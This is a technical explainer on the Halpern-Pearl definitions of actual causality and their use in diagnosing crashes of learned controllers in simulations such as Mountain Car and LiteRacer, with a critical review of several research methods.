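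Suppose that in every successful braking run, the estimated distance falls smoothly and the brake pressure rises within 0.2 seconds of a braking command. In the failed run, the distance estimate jumps from 30 to 60 m, the controller releases the brakes, and the car crashes. Brake pressure still matches the braking commands, so the first departure from normal behaviour is in the perception component, and the engineer can start looking there.

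This kind of diagnosis requires access to internal signals. Elimelech and colleagues point out that a debugger-based explanation method must instrument the system's model, which may be impossible if the model is proprietary. The learned properties also depend on which successful runs the engineers recorded. If none of those runs included a hill, a harmless change in speed on a slope could look like part of the failure.

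Even a real anomaly that comes before a crash may not have caused it. In the example, the car might have been too close to stop even with a correct distance estimate. To find out, the engineer would have to correct the estimate in a simulation and rerun the rest of the drive.

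## What it means for an event to be the actual cause of a failure

Crash statistics can support a general claim such as "bad distance estimates cause crashes", which is a claim about type causality. Whether a bad estimate was the actual cause of yesterday's crash depends on what would have happened yesterday with a correct one. Rerunning the drive with only the estimate corrected tests this claim, but the result applies only to that drive. *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) calls actual causality backward-looking because it concerns an event that has already happened.

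Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published an influential definition of an actual cause in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the definition. All three versions start from a causal model.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model consists of variables and equations. Some variables get their values from outside the model, and these values are called the context. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of the rest. If no variable depends on itself, even indirectly, the context determines all the values.

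A causal model of a feedback controller can satisfy the rule against loops by giving each moment its own variables. A command then changes the car's later position, and that position changes the next command, without any variable affecting itself. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) models Mountain Car this way. The context consists of the starting position, the starting velocity and gravity, and each later position, velocity and command is a separate variable.

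Now take a car with a learned controller and a simple backup that brakes whenever the learned controller does not. Let L = 1 mean that the learned controller brakes, B = 1 that the backup brakes, and S = 1 that the car stops in time:

B = not L
S = L or B

The context determines L. On this drive the network recognises the obstacle and brakes, so L = 1, B = 0 and S = 1.

An intervention, written X ← x, replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. After L ← 0, the equation for B still applies, so the backup brakes. After both L ← 0 and B ← 0, neither controller brakes, even though the equation for B would have made the backup brake.

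### Why a backup defeats the but-for test

Lawyers commonly use the but-for test, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. When a learned controller brakes and stops a car that a backup controller would otherwise have stopped, the learned controller fails this test because the car would have stopped anyway. The backup also fails because it did nothing. Under the test, then, neither controller caused the stop, even though the learned controller stopped the car.

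Philosophers call this preemption. In their standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and shatters it. Billy never misses, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy had not thrown. People still say that Suzy broke it, because her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not. Preemption is rare in everyday life but routine in a machine with a backup, because the backup is there so that the outcome does not depend on the main controller.

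### The three conditions

Halpern's 2015 definition keeps the but-for test but allows other facts about the actual run to be held fixed. Let M be the model, u the context and φ the outcome. The candidate cause X = x can involve one variable or several. The notation (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] φ means that φ would hold in that context after the intervention. X = x is an actual cause of φ if it meets three conditions:

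- **AC1:** Both the candidate cause and the outcome happened.
 (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) ∧ φ
- **AC2:** There is a set W of other variables, with actual values w, and an alternative value x′ for X, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome.
 (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ
- **AC3:** The candidate contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of X meets AC1 and AC2.

Without AC3, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, dropping it and sneezing would also count as a cause. The set W can be empty, in which case AC2 becomes the but-for test, so any single event that passes that test is an actual cause.

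Four runs of the model settle the backup case:

| Intervention | Learned controller brakes (L) | Backup brakes (B) | Car stops (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | yes |
| L ← 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| L ← 0, with B held at 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| B ← 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The third run satisfies AC2, so the learned controller's braking is an actual cause of the stop. The backup's inactivity is not a cause, because no choice of W makes the car crash when B changes to 1.

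### Crashes with more than one cause

Two faults can both be causes if the crash would not have happened without each of them. In the braking example from the section on Simplex, the car is 27.99 m from the obstacle at 20.2 m/s when the learned controller proposes full acceleration for the second time. If the decision module is one cycle late and lets the command through before the backup brakes, the car has 25.96 m left but needs 26.01 m to stop. It hits the obstacle at just under 1 m/s.

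Let C = 1 mean that the learned controller gave the bad command and D = 1 that the switch was late, so that

crash = C and D

If the learned controller had braked, or if the module had switched on time, the car would have stopped 2.49 m short. Each fault satisfies AC2 with no other variables held fixed, so each is an actual cause. The two faults together are not an actual cause, because AC3 requires a cause to be minimal. The definition therefore doesn't justify naming only one of the faults as the cause.

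Overdetermination is different because either fault would have been enough alone. If the network fails to brake when the brakes have also failed, correcting only the network would not prevent the crash, and neither would repairing only the brakes. Under the 2015 definition, the two faults together form one cause, and each is only "part of a cause". Halpern discusses a forest fire that lightning and an arsonist both started, though either would have been enough, and considers it an advantage that his definition distinguishes this case from one in which the fire needed both.

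### How the earlier versions differ

The 2001 and 2005 versions let an investigator set the variables in W to values they did not actually have. In the crash with failed brakes, the investigator can suppose that the brakes worked, and the crash then depends on whether the network fails. The same test applies to the brakes, so each fault counts as a separate cause.

This freedom would produce too many causes, so the earlier versions add a second test. Let w* be the imagined values of W, and Z all the remaining variables, with actual values z. The 2005 version splits AC2 into two parts:

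(a) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w*] ¬φ
(b) (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x, W′ ← w*, Z′ ← z] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z

Part (b) requires the outcome to survive all these changes as long as X keeps its actual value. The 2001 version tests only changes to the whole of W, so it can accept a false cause. Suppose A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with another gun. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of death because, if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner's death would have depended on whether A loaded the gun. The 2005 version also tests removing C's shot alone. The prisoner then lives, so this version rejects A's loading as a cause.

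The 2005 version still gives some strange results. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a man's coffee, but the assassin has already decided not to poison it. Under the 2005 version, the antidote is a cause of the man's survival, because it would have saved him if the coffee had been poisoned. By the same reasoning, braking on an empty road would count as a cause of a car not crashing. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is not a cause by itself, but it is part of a cause that also includes the assassin's decision not to poison the coffee.

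Halpern proves that the 2015 version is the strictest of the three, since anything that is part of a cause under it is also a cause under the other two. He knows of no way to prove any definition right and argues only that a good one should be useful. Research on learned controllers has not settled on one version. Lu and colleagues state AC2 in its 2001 form, as do Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, so readers comparing their results with later work have to check which definition each paper uses.

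### Degree of responsibility

Causality is all or nothing, but some causes seem to matter more than others. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), therefore define a degree of responsibility:

degree = 1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must move from their actual values before the outcome depends on the candidate. An event that is not a cause has degree 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each winning vote has degree 1.

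Suppose a car has three perception networks and drives on if at least two report a clear road. All three miss an obstacle, and the car crashes. Correcting one network would not have prevented the crash, because the other two would have outvoted it. But if we suppose that one of the other two was correct, the outcome depends on the first network. So k = 1, and each network has degree 1/2. If only two networks had missed the obstacle, each of those would have degree 1 and the third would have degree 0.

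Chockler and Halpern based their measure on the 2001 definition. Yaacov and colleagues use a form adapted to the 2015 definition, in which a variable's degree is 1 divided by the size of the smallest cause that contains it. In this example, any two of the three networks form a smallest cause, so the degree is again 1/2. Yaacov and colleagues also propose a version that accounts for how far each variable has to move.

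For a good outcome, low degrees indicate fault tolerance. If any one of three components alone can keep a system safe and all three work, each has degree 1/3, and the system stays safe if any two fail.

The measure can also give the same result as if no backup existed. In the stopped car, AC2 holds with B kept at its actual value, so k = 0 and the learned controller has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern found the same with Suzy. Her throw has degree 1 if one may imagine that Billy throws and misses. If that is ruled out because Billy never misses, one has to imagine that he does not throw, and the degree falls to 1/2. Likewise, an engineer could add a variable for whether the backup is switched on and imagine it switched off. If the engineer also rules out a working backup that fails to brake, the learned controller's degree is 1/2.

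Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as the degree of responsibility it should have expected, given what it knew beforehand. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten holds live bullets and nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10. Neither number measures moral guilt, because the definitions leave out the agent's intentions and alternative actions.

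### How hard it is to find a cause

Testing one command against AC2 can require a very large search. If a car issues 100 commands in ten seconds, there are 2⁹⁹ ways to choose which of the other 99 to hold fixed. The exact difficulty depends on the version of the definition:

| Version | Is this set of events a cause? | Is this single event a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, or NP-complete if every variable has only two values | the same, because every cause is a single event |
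| 2005 | D₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| 2015 | Dᵖ-complete | NP-complete |

A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. In an NP problem, a "yes" answer can be checked quickly with a short hint. Under the 2015 version, the hint is the set W and the alternative value x′, and the check is one run of the model. A cause with several variables must also pass AC3, which requires showing the opposite kind of fact, that no smaller cause exists. Dᵖ contains problems that combine an NP task with a task of this opposite kind. Σ₂ᵖ is probably harder than either, because even with the right hint one must rule out every counterexample, as part (b) requires. D₂ᵖ contains problems that combine a Σ₂ᵖ task with a task of the opposite kind.

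Thomas Eiter and Thomas Lukasiewicz proved the results for the 2001 version, and Halpern proved those for the 2015 version. In *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues proved those for the 2005 version. They also showed that finding a single event's degree of responsibility takes only a few more questions of the same difficulty, because a program can find k by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

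The literature sometimes confuses these results. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour state the 2001 conditions but describe the problem as Dᵖ-complete, which is the result for the 2015 version. Under the 2001 conditions, the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

All these results describe the worst case, so a particular crash may be much easier to analyse. They also assume that each variable has finitely many possible values, but a continuous braking command has infinitely many. *Searching for Actual Causes* (2025) proposes approximate algorithms whose precision the user can adjust.

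### The choice of variables and of what is normal

The main philosophical objection is that the verdict depends on how somebody chose to describe the event. Each of these models is a reasonable description of the car with a backup, and in each the learned controller brakes and the car stops:

| Variable added to L and S | Equation for S | Is L = 1 a cause of the stop under the 2015 version? |
|---|---|---|
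| Whether the backup brakes (B = not L) | L or B | yes |
| Whether the backup is working (A = 1) | L or A | only together with A = 1 |
| Which controller does the braking | the car stops either way | no |

Halpern and Pearl accept in *Causes and Explanations* (2005) that the choice of variables is subjective and that the level of detail can change what counts as a cause. They reply that people's causal judgements depend on the process that led to the outcome, so a model should represent that process. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011), by Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, concludes that anyone who makes a causal claim must justify the model behind it, and that principles for doing so are still at an early stage.

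In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2014) examines five published counterexamples and argues that in each, two different stories fit the same simple model. He separates the stories by adding variables for the mechanism or by changing which variables are taken as given, and the definition then gives a sensible result for each. In the bottle example, the added variables record whose rock hit the bottle.

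But Halpern also proves that adding variables can make an event alternate between cause and non-cause forever, even if every new model gives the same results as the old one for the original variables. His remedy is to count an imagined world as evidence of causation only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. If it is abnormal for a variable to depart from its equation, then adding variables can turn a cause into a non-cause, but never the reverse.

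People's judgments provide independent support for taking normality into account. People judge the bottle and the unpoisoned coffee differently, even though the simplest models of the two cases have the same equations. Halpern (2008) concludes in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that causality must involve more than equations.

Unfortunately, this remedy reverses the verdict in the backup example. The learned controller counts as a cause only because of an imagined world in which it does not brake and the backup, contrary to its own equation, does not brake either. That world is less normal than the actual drive, so under the stricter definition the learned controller did not cause the stop. Suzy's throw would also not count as a cause of the bottle breaking if a miss by Billy counts as abnormal.

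Halpern's 2015 paper discusses a railway example with the same structure as the backup. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin, so the train arrives either way. If the variables record which track the train took, the flip is a cause of the arrival, because one can hold fixed the fact that the train did not go left. Halpern sets this result aside because it would be abnormal for a train not to take the left track when the switch points left. Setting it aside seems right for the train but wrong for the car, even though the same equations describe both cases.

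A milder approach uses normality to rank causes instead of excluding them. The learned controller's braking is then still a cause of the stop, but a weaker one than an event whose absence would have led to a crash without any further malfunction. Halpern cites experiments suggesting that people rank causes in roughly this way. Ranking also seems better for safety engineering, because engineers have to plan for a backup that fails to respond, even though such a failure is abnormal.

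Some philosophers still want a different definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes one that agrees with the 2015 version on all but one of Halpern and Pearl's examples, and Halpern accepts that the 2015 version is wrong on that one. The British Society for the Philosophy of Science published a critical review of Halpern's book, *Actual Causality*, in which the reviewers argue that a formula that works well for mechanical systems can clash with intuition in law and everyday life, where judgements vary with how people describe events.

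Cyber-physical systems are closer to the mechanical case. Most of the equations come from their physics and software, and the variables can often be drawn from a written specification, as Halpern notes about work on software errors. Engineers still have to decide whether investigators may consider a hypothetical case in which a backup fails to respond, and they should decide this before they see whose component the answer would implicate.

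## Finding which of the controller's decisions caused a failure

To apply the definition of an actual cause to a learned controller, engineers need a causal model of that controller. Network weights make poor variables because there are many of them and the supplier may keep them secret. Lu and colleagues therefore model which command the controller gives for each input. They assume an exact, deterministic simulator in which engineers can replace any of these commands and check whether the run still fails.

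### Turning the controller into a table

Position and velocity are continuous, so a separate variable for every input would mean infinitely many variables. Lu and colleagues instead divide the inputs and the commands into cells, and give every input in a cell the same command, the centre of one command cell. They keep halving the cells until each input cell leads to a single command cell and the resulting table fails the task as the network did. For the Mountain Car network that missed its deadline, this gave 252 input cells (18 intervals of position by 14 of velocity) and 20 command cells, each 0.1 wide.

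A continuous controller almost never exactly meets the requirement that each input cell map to one command cell. If its command rises smoothly from −1 to 1, it crosses every boundary between command cells, and some input cell will almost certainly straddle each crossing, however small the cells are. Engineers could avoid the problem by assigning each input cell the command the controller gives at its centre, and they could still check that the table reproduces the failure.

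Lu and colleagues use 20 yes-or-no variables per input cell, where the k-th variable records whether the command is in command cell k or higher. Moving a command from cell 3 to cell 4 changes one variable, and moving it from cell 3 to cell 9 changes six. With only one variable per input cell, a tiny change of command and a complete reversal would both count as one change. The Mountain Car model has 5,040 of these variables, which can describe 20²⁵² different tables, or about 10³²⁸.

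### From a random success back towards the original

The search for a cause has four steps:

1. Draw a random table and simulate it. Repeat until one reaches the hilltop in time.
2. List the variables in which this table differs from the original.
3. Restore these variables to their original values one at a time, simulating after each change. Keep the restoration if the car still succeeds, and undo it if not.
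4. Report the original values of the variables that still differ as the actual cause, and the new table as the repair.

Lu and colleagues found three successful tables. In the one they describe in detail, 153 of the 252 input cells still had different commands from the original after the restoration. Restoring the variables one by one took 9,149 seconds and 1,231 simulations. A binary search, which jumps part of the way back and then narrows down where success turns into failure, took 4,965 seconds and 880 simulations. All three repaired tables got the car to the hilltop before the deadline.

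In the experiment, the same car succeeded from the same start with other commands, so the network's commands mattered. But a cause that covers 61% of the table is little help to an engineer deciding which decision to correct.

The 153-cell cause is also larger than a minimal cause can be. A car that arrives before step 110 passes through at most 110 input cells, and restoring the original commands in all the other cells would not change its run. At least 43 of the 153 cells therefore don't belong in the cause. They may have been left in because of the order in which the procedure restores commands. As printed, it goes through each cell's variables from the lowest threshold to the highest, which works when the original command was higher than the current one. If it has to lower a command from cell 9 to cell 3, its first change produces a contradiction, because the command is then below cell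 4 but still in cell 5 or above.

### When restoring one change at a time is not enough

Even in the right order, restoring the original commands one by one is certain to find a minimal change only if the outcome is monotone, meaning that restoring more of them never turns a failure back into a success. Driving outcomes are not monotone. Suppose a network drives straight into an obstacle, and the random search finds an alternative that brakes but also steers left and then right again, well before the obstacle.

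| Changes to the original run | Result |
|---|---|
| brake, steer left, steer right | stops safely |
| steer left, steer right | hits the obstacle |
| brake, steer right | leaves the road |
| brake, steer left | leaves the road |
| brake | stops safely |

Undoing any one of the three changes leads to a failure, so the procedure keeps all three, even though braking alone was enough. Undoing changes in pairs would solve this example, but others would require undoing three or more at once, and n changes have 2ⁿ subsets. The same difficulty arises in Mountain Car, because changing one command can send the car through different cells for the rest of the run. Binary search can also miss a success that lies beyond the first failure on the way back.

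The procedure finds a working repair, but not necessarily the smallest one. At best, no single change can be removed from the repair without breaking it. Lu and colleagues argue in their proof that no smaller set of changes can work, because the random search would have returned it, but the search returns the first success it draws, which need not be the smallest.

Treating the whole set as the cause also does not match the 2001 conditions that Lu and colleagues use, under which every cause is a single event. If no single change can be undone without a failure, each of the original values is a cause by itself, with the other changes as the imagined values of W. The whole set fits Halpern's 2015 definition better, provided that it is minimal.

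### What a failed search shows

The random search may never find a table that succeeds. Lu and colleagues stop it after

N = (1/p − 1)z²

failures, rounded up, where p is a chosen success rate and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.001, N is 999 × 3.84, or 3,838. After that many failures in a row, they can say with 95% confidence that at most one random table in 1,000 succeeds. The formula is somewhat cautious. If one table in 1,000 did succeed, the chance of 2,995 failures in a row would already be just under 5%.

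Such a result is not strong evidence that the controller did not cause the failure, though Lu and colleagues treat it as such. The definition requires only one alternative that would have prevented the failure, and one in 1,000 of 10³²⁸ tables is still 10³²⁵. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a small share of such a large space can contain a great many solutions. Random tables also make very poor controllers, since they may push left in one cell and right in the next. Thousands of them could fail at a task that an ordinary controller performs easily.

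An engineer can rule out the controller as the cause of a failure only by showing that no commands could have succeeded. For a plant with as few variables as Mountain Car, a reachability calculation might determine directly whether any could have.

### Repairing a controller without breaking what works

The causal repair applies to a single starting state, with the car at rest at −0.5. Lu and colleagues warn that the new commands may cause failures from other starts. Several of the same researchers took up that problem in a follow-up. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, adjust the network's weights and make no attempt to find a cause. Their method works as follows:

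1. Divide the possible starting states into small regions, and use the verifier Verisig to find regions from which every run provably succeeds.
2. Simulate 100 starts in each region to find the regions that contain failures.
3. Change the weights slightly at random, favouring changes that raise the robustness value in one failing region. Reject any change that makes a simulated run from a protected region fail.
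4. Protect each repaired region as well, and continue with the next one, taking those closest to success first.
5. Run the verifier again on the final network.

Verisig, the closed-loop tool described earlier, never verifies a region that contains a failure, but it can fail to verify a region where every run succeeds.

The researchers tested the method on Mountain Car and on a simulated underwater vehicle that has to keep its distance from a pipeline.

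| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions in total | 2,000 | 900 |
| Verified before the repair | 141 | 366 |
| Failing before the repair | 896 | 523 |
| Repaired, with protection | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Verified regions lost, with protection | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired, without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Verified regions lost, without protection | 9 | 29 |

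Protecting proven behaviour did not reduce the number of repairs for the underwater vehicle, but it reduced them by about a third for Mountain Car. The protection also covers only what the verifier could prove. Before the repair, 523 Mountain Car regions failed, and another 11 had no proof but showed no failures. After the repair, 410 regions failed. Only 400 of these were among the original 523, so the other 10 must have come from the 11 unproven regions. The method's guarantee held, but engineers cannot assume that it preserves all good behaviour.

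*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) takes corrections from failed reachability proofs and turns them into a small patch for the controller, much as chip designers patch a finished circuit instead of redesigning it.

### Looking for causes among recorded runs

Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour search a log of recorded runs instead of simulating new alternatives. Their conditions follow the pattern "exists, exists, for all". An event c is a cause of the failure if:

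- there exists a run in which c happens and the failure follows;
- there exists a run in which neither c nor the failure happens;
- for all runs that match the failing run in the variables Z, which lie on the path from cause to effect, but differ from it in the remaining variables W, the failure follows whenever c happens.

In their Mountain Car example, one run begins by accelerating right and fails, while another begins by accelerating left and reaches the flag. They conclude that accelerating right at the first step caused the failure. The for-all condition has no effect here because W is empty and no run can differ in it, so the conclusion depends only on comparing the failed run with the successful one.

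Such a comparison can single out the wrong decision. Suppose a log contains two drives that start 30 m from the obstacle at 20 m/s. One network fails to detect the obstacle and accelerates until it crashes, while another brakes and stops. With W empty, accelerating in the first cycle meets all the conditions. But if an engineer replaced only that command with braking, the first network would accelerate again 0.1 seconds later and still crash. The drive that stopped also differs in every later decision, because a different network made those decisions.

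#### Making the search faster

A solver can check these conditions directly, but it becomes slow on large logs. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour therefore use two kinds of approximation.

For the "exists" conditions, the program searches a small share of the runs and adds more if it finds nothing. This under-approximation is safe because any run found in the smaller set is also in the full log. On 1,000 Mountain Car runs, the search took 28 rounds and about one second when it started with 1% of the log, and two rounds and a tenth of a second when it started with 10%.

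Checking a subset of runs can't establish the "for all" condition, because an omitted run might be the exception. The program instead merges similar states into a simpler model, an over-approximation that contains every recorded run and possibly some that never happened. If the condition holds throughout this model, it should hold for the recorded runs. If the program finds an exception that never happened, it removes that run from the model and checks again. The search may go on forever without finding a cause.

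#### Three case studies

The researchers tested the method on Mountain Car, a simulated lunar lander and an F-16 autopilot. The autopilot plans ahead with a model of the aircraft and is not a learned controller.

| Task | Controllers | Successful runs | Example of a reported cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 47 neural networks | 17% | accelerating right at the first step |
| Lunar lander | more than 570 neural networks | 11% | firing the main engine when too far left of the pad |
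| F-16 climbing to a set altitude | conventional autopilot | 21% | too much throttle at the first step |

In a second F-16 test, which involved recovering from a dangerous position near the ground, 33% of runs succeeded.

On the lander, the method handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. The solver alone reached the 1,200-second limit at 20,000 runs. An ordinary data search without the approximations reached that limit at 55,000 runs, so some of the improvement came from replacing the solver.

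The lander example is the most convincing of the three. Two landers reached the same position left of the pad. One fired its main engine and missed, and the other fired its left engine and landed. The F-16 example is weaker because the failing run not only used more throttle than the successful run at the first step, but also applied full throttle and pulled up much harder at the second. Changing only the first throttle setting and rerunning the simulation would show whether that decision was enough to cause the failure.

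Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour look for causes within a given set of runs, so an unrecorded run could overturn the result. They also leave out the minimality condition, which means a reported cause may include irrelevant details, such as the sneeze that accompanies the dropped cigarette.

#### A gap in the soundness proof

The method needs a proof that a cause found with the approximations is also a cause in the full log. This is straightforward to prove for the "exists" conditions. The printed proof for the "for all" condition is meant to be by contradiction, but it starts from the wrong negation.

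The condition has the form "every run with property P fails", where P means that the run matches in Z, differs in W and contains the cause. Its negation is "some run has P and does not fail". The proof instead considers a run that lacks P and fails. Ruling out such a run does not prove the condition, because the run would not violate it.

The usual argument for over-approximation resolves most of this problem. For any recorded run that has P and does not fail, the simplified model contains a counterpart. If merging states preserves everything that P and the failure depend on, the counterpart also has P and does not fail, so the check would have found this exception.

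However, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour require merging to preserve agreement on Z but not differences in W. Suppose W contains the brake temperature, and the exception differs from the failing run only in having cooler brakes. If the program merges hot and cool brakes into one state, the exception's counterpart no longer differs from the failing run in W, and the check ignores it. The theorem must therefore also assume that merging preserves W. The same group's later paper, *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, adds a requirement of this kind.

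### Causes that only raise the probability of failure

That later work deals with noisy systems, where the same decision can lead to success or failure. It uses the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn's definition of a cause, under which a cause must make the effect more likely than it would be without the cause, with the variables in W unchanged.

In a small Mountain Car example, the car has a 0.5 probability of entering a state in which it moves slowly and accelerates right. The probability that it enters this state and then fails is 0.345, while the probability that it avoids the state and fails is 0.15, so the state counts as a cause.

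The printed formula does not match this calculation. It uses the probability of entering the state, as long as failure is still possible from there. Suppose half of all runs enter a state, and the car fails in 1% of those runs but in 30% of the runs that avoid it. The formula would compare 0.5, the probability of entering the state, with 0.15, the probability of avoiding it and failing. It would then count the state as a cause of failure, although entering it makes failure much less likely.

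Abstraction again saves time on large models, cutting the search on an F-16 model with 13,842 states from 2 hours 40 minutes to under 7 minutes. The case studies used artificial noise with randomly generated probabilities, so they test the algorithm more than they explain real failures. In one F-16 example, the reported cause was a combination of altitude, speed, angles and g-force that the aircraft reached through turbulence. It contained no command, so an engineer cannot use it to identify which of the autopilot's decisions to change.

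*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* leaves two extensions to future work: models in which a decision-maker still has choices to make, and partially observable systems. Partial observability matters for any car that relies on a camera, because the controller acts on an estimate that may be wrong.

Even if we know exactly how likely each action is to cause a failure, we may not know what would have happened in one particular run had the controller acted differently. Suppose accelerating leads to a crash in 50% of cases and braking in 10%. A car accelerated and crashed. If braking leads to a crash only in situations where accelerating would have been safe, braking would certainly have prevented this crash. If braking leads to a crash only in situations where accelerating does too, it would have failed to prevent one in five of the crashes that follow accelerating.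 The chance that braking would have prevented this crash is therefore between 80% and 100%, and the two crash rates alone cannot narrow that range.

Estimating the rates from limited data adds more uncertainty. In *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) calculate bounds that allow for both sources of uncertainty. They also search for the smallest change to the decisions that would achieve a desired outcome even under pessimistic assumptions.

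## Finding which features of the surroundings caused a failure

After a crash on a track full of obstacles, engineers can look for the cause by changing the track rather than the controller's commands. They need only a simulator that takes a scene and shows how the drive ends, so they can study a neural network without seeing inside it. Elimelech and colleagues did this with a simulated car whose network reads a laser scan of the track ahead and sets the acceleration and steering. They looked for a small set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed.

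Suppose a track has four obstacles, A to D. The car swerves around A, gets too close to C, and hits it. The car still hits C when only A and C are on the track, but drives safely past C when it is the only obstacle. A and C together therefore explain the crash, and B and D played no part.

To define this in general, let hit(E) be the obstacle the car hits when only the obstacles in the set E are on the track, and let S be the full scene. E is a sufficient explanation if

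hit(E) = hit(S), and hit(E′) ≠ hit(S) for every smaller set E′ within E

The idea comes from image classification, where researchers black out pixels to find a small set that still gives the same classification.

### Adapting the method to a moving car

Unlike an image classifier, which receives the whole picture at once and returns one label, a car sees its surroundings bit by bit, and its drive can end in many ways. Elimelech and colleagues make three corrections to allow for such differences.

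The method keeps the shape of the track fixed. The simulator places obstacles relative to the track, so changing a bend would also move the obstacles along it. The track also can't be removed the way an obstacle can. Every explanation therefore applies only to the track on which the crash happened, and the method can never identify an overly sharp bend as the cause.

They also leave out obstacles that the car had not observed before it crashed. If it crashes near the start, obstacles near the finish cannot have influenced its steering.

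Finally, they count two crashes as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. In one of their examples, removing an obstacle makes the car crash somewhere else. If any crash counted as the same outcome, the remaining obstacles would seem to explain the original crash when they explain the new one. Requiring an identical path would be too strict, because removing almost any obstacle shifts the path slightly. Engineers have to choose a definition between these extremes. This one treats a light touch and a high-speed impact as the same crash if they involve the same obstacle.

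### Searching with fewer simulations

With n observed obstacles there are 2ⁿ sets to try, and each requires a simulation. Elimelech and colleagues shorten the search by first estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

1. Remove random sets of obstacles from the original scene, simulating the drive each time.
2. Keep the sets whose removal changed the outcome, and discard any that contain a smaller such set.
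3. Give each obstacle a responsibility of 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining set that contains it, or 0 if no set does.
4. Start with an empty track and add obstacles in order of responsibility until the original crash happens again.
5. Try the subsets of these obstacles to find a smaller explanation.

They tested the method on 32 crashes in LiteRacer, an open-source simulator, with eight crashes for each number of obstacles. The table shows the median number of simulations, including the random samples from the first step.

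| Obstacles on the track | Exhaustive search | Guided, 100 samples | Guided, 200 samples | Guided, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search always found explanations as small as those from exhaustive search, with a median of three obstacles in the 15-obstacle scenes. With 200 samples and without the last step, it needed only 207 simulations for these scenes, but its explanations contained a median of 7.5 obstacles.

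Guided search is wasteful in small scenes. With six obstacles, exhaustive search takes 64 simulations, fewer than guided search uses for sampling. Guidance can also be useless in large scenes if there are too few samples. With 15 obstacles and 100 samples, the search added a median of 9.5 obstacles before the crash happened again. The total of 1,261 simulations is consistent with 100 for sampling, about nine for building this list of obstacles and 1,152 for shortening it, so the ranking apparently saved no simulations in a typical case. An engineer with a new crash does not know beforehand how many samples will be enough.

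The crashes also differed more than the medians show. The number of simulations in an exhaustive search is always a power of two, and the median of 1,152 is the average of 256 and 2,048, so the two middle crashes of the eight involved 8 and 11 observed obstacles. Searching over all 15 obstacles would have taken 32,768 simulations, so leaving out unobserved obstacles greatly reduces the number of simulations as well as preventing wrong answers.

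### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and it can make very different obstacles seem equally important. Yaacov and colleagues therefore move obstacles by varying amounts. They define an obstacle's responsibility as

1/(1 + d)

where d is the size of the smallest change to the scene that involves this obstacle and alters the outcome. If a tiny shift is enough, the responsibility is close to 1.

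In their example, removing any one of five obstacles prevents the original crash, so each has a responsibility of 1 under the older measure. The new measure separates them:

| Obstacle | Responsibility by removal | Responsibility by distance | Distance d | In the sufficient explanation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 | no |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 | no |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 | yes |
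| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 | yes |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 | yes |

The three obstacles that reproduce the crash by themselves now come first, so a search that adds obstacles in this order finds them immediately.

These values are estimates from 200 random changes. A random change often moves several obstacles at once, so an obstacle can get credit for a change in which it made no difference. The values also depend on how d measures distance. Obstacle positions run from 0 to 1 both across and along the track, so if d uses these numbers directly, sliding an obstacle from one side to the other counts as much as moving it from the start to the finish.

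Yaacov and colleagues tested the measure on 1,500 crashes with 10 to 14 obstacles. They used 12 track types in LiteRacer and three in MetaDrive, another open-source driving simulator, each with its own neural controller. Ranking by distance consistently led to an explanation in fewer simulations than ranking by removal. The advantage largely remained with a second distance measure, which compares the overall layout of the obstacles.

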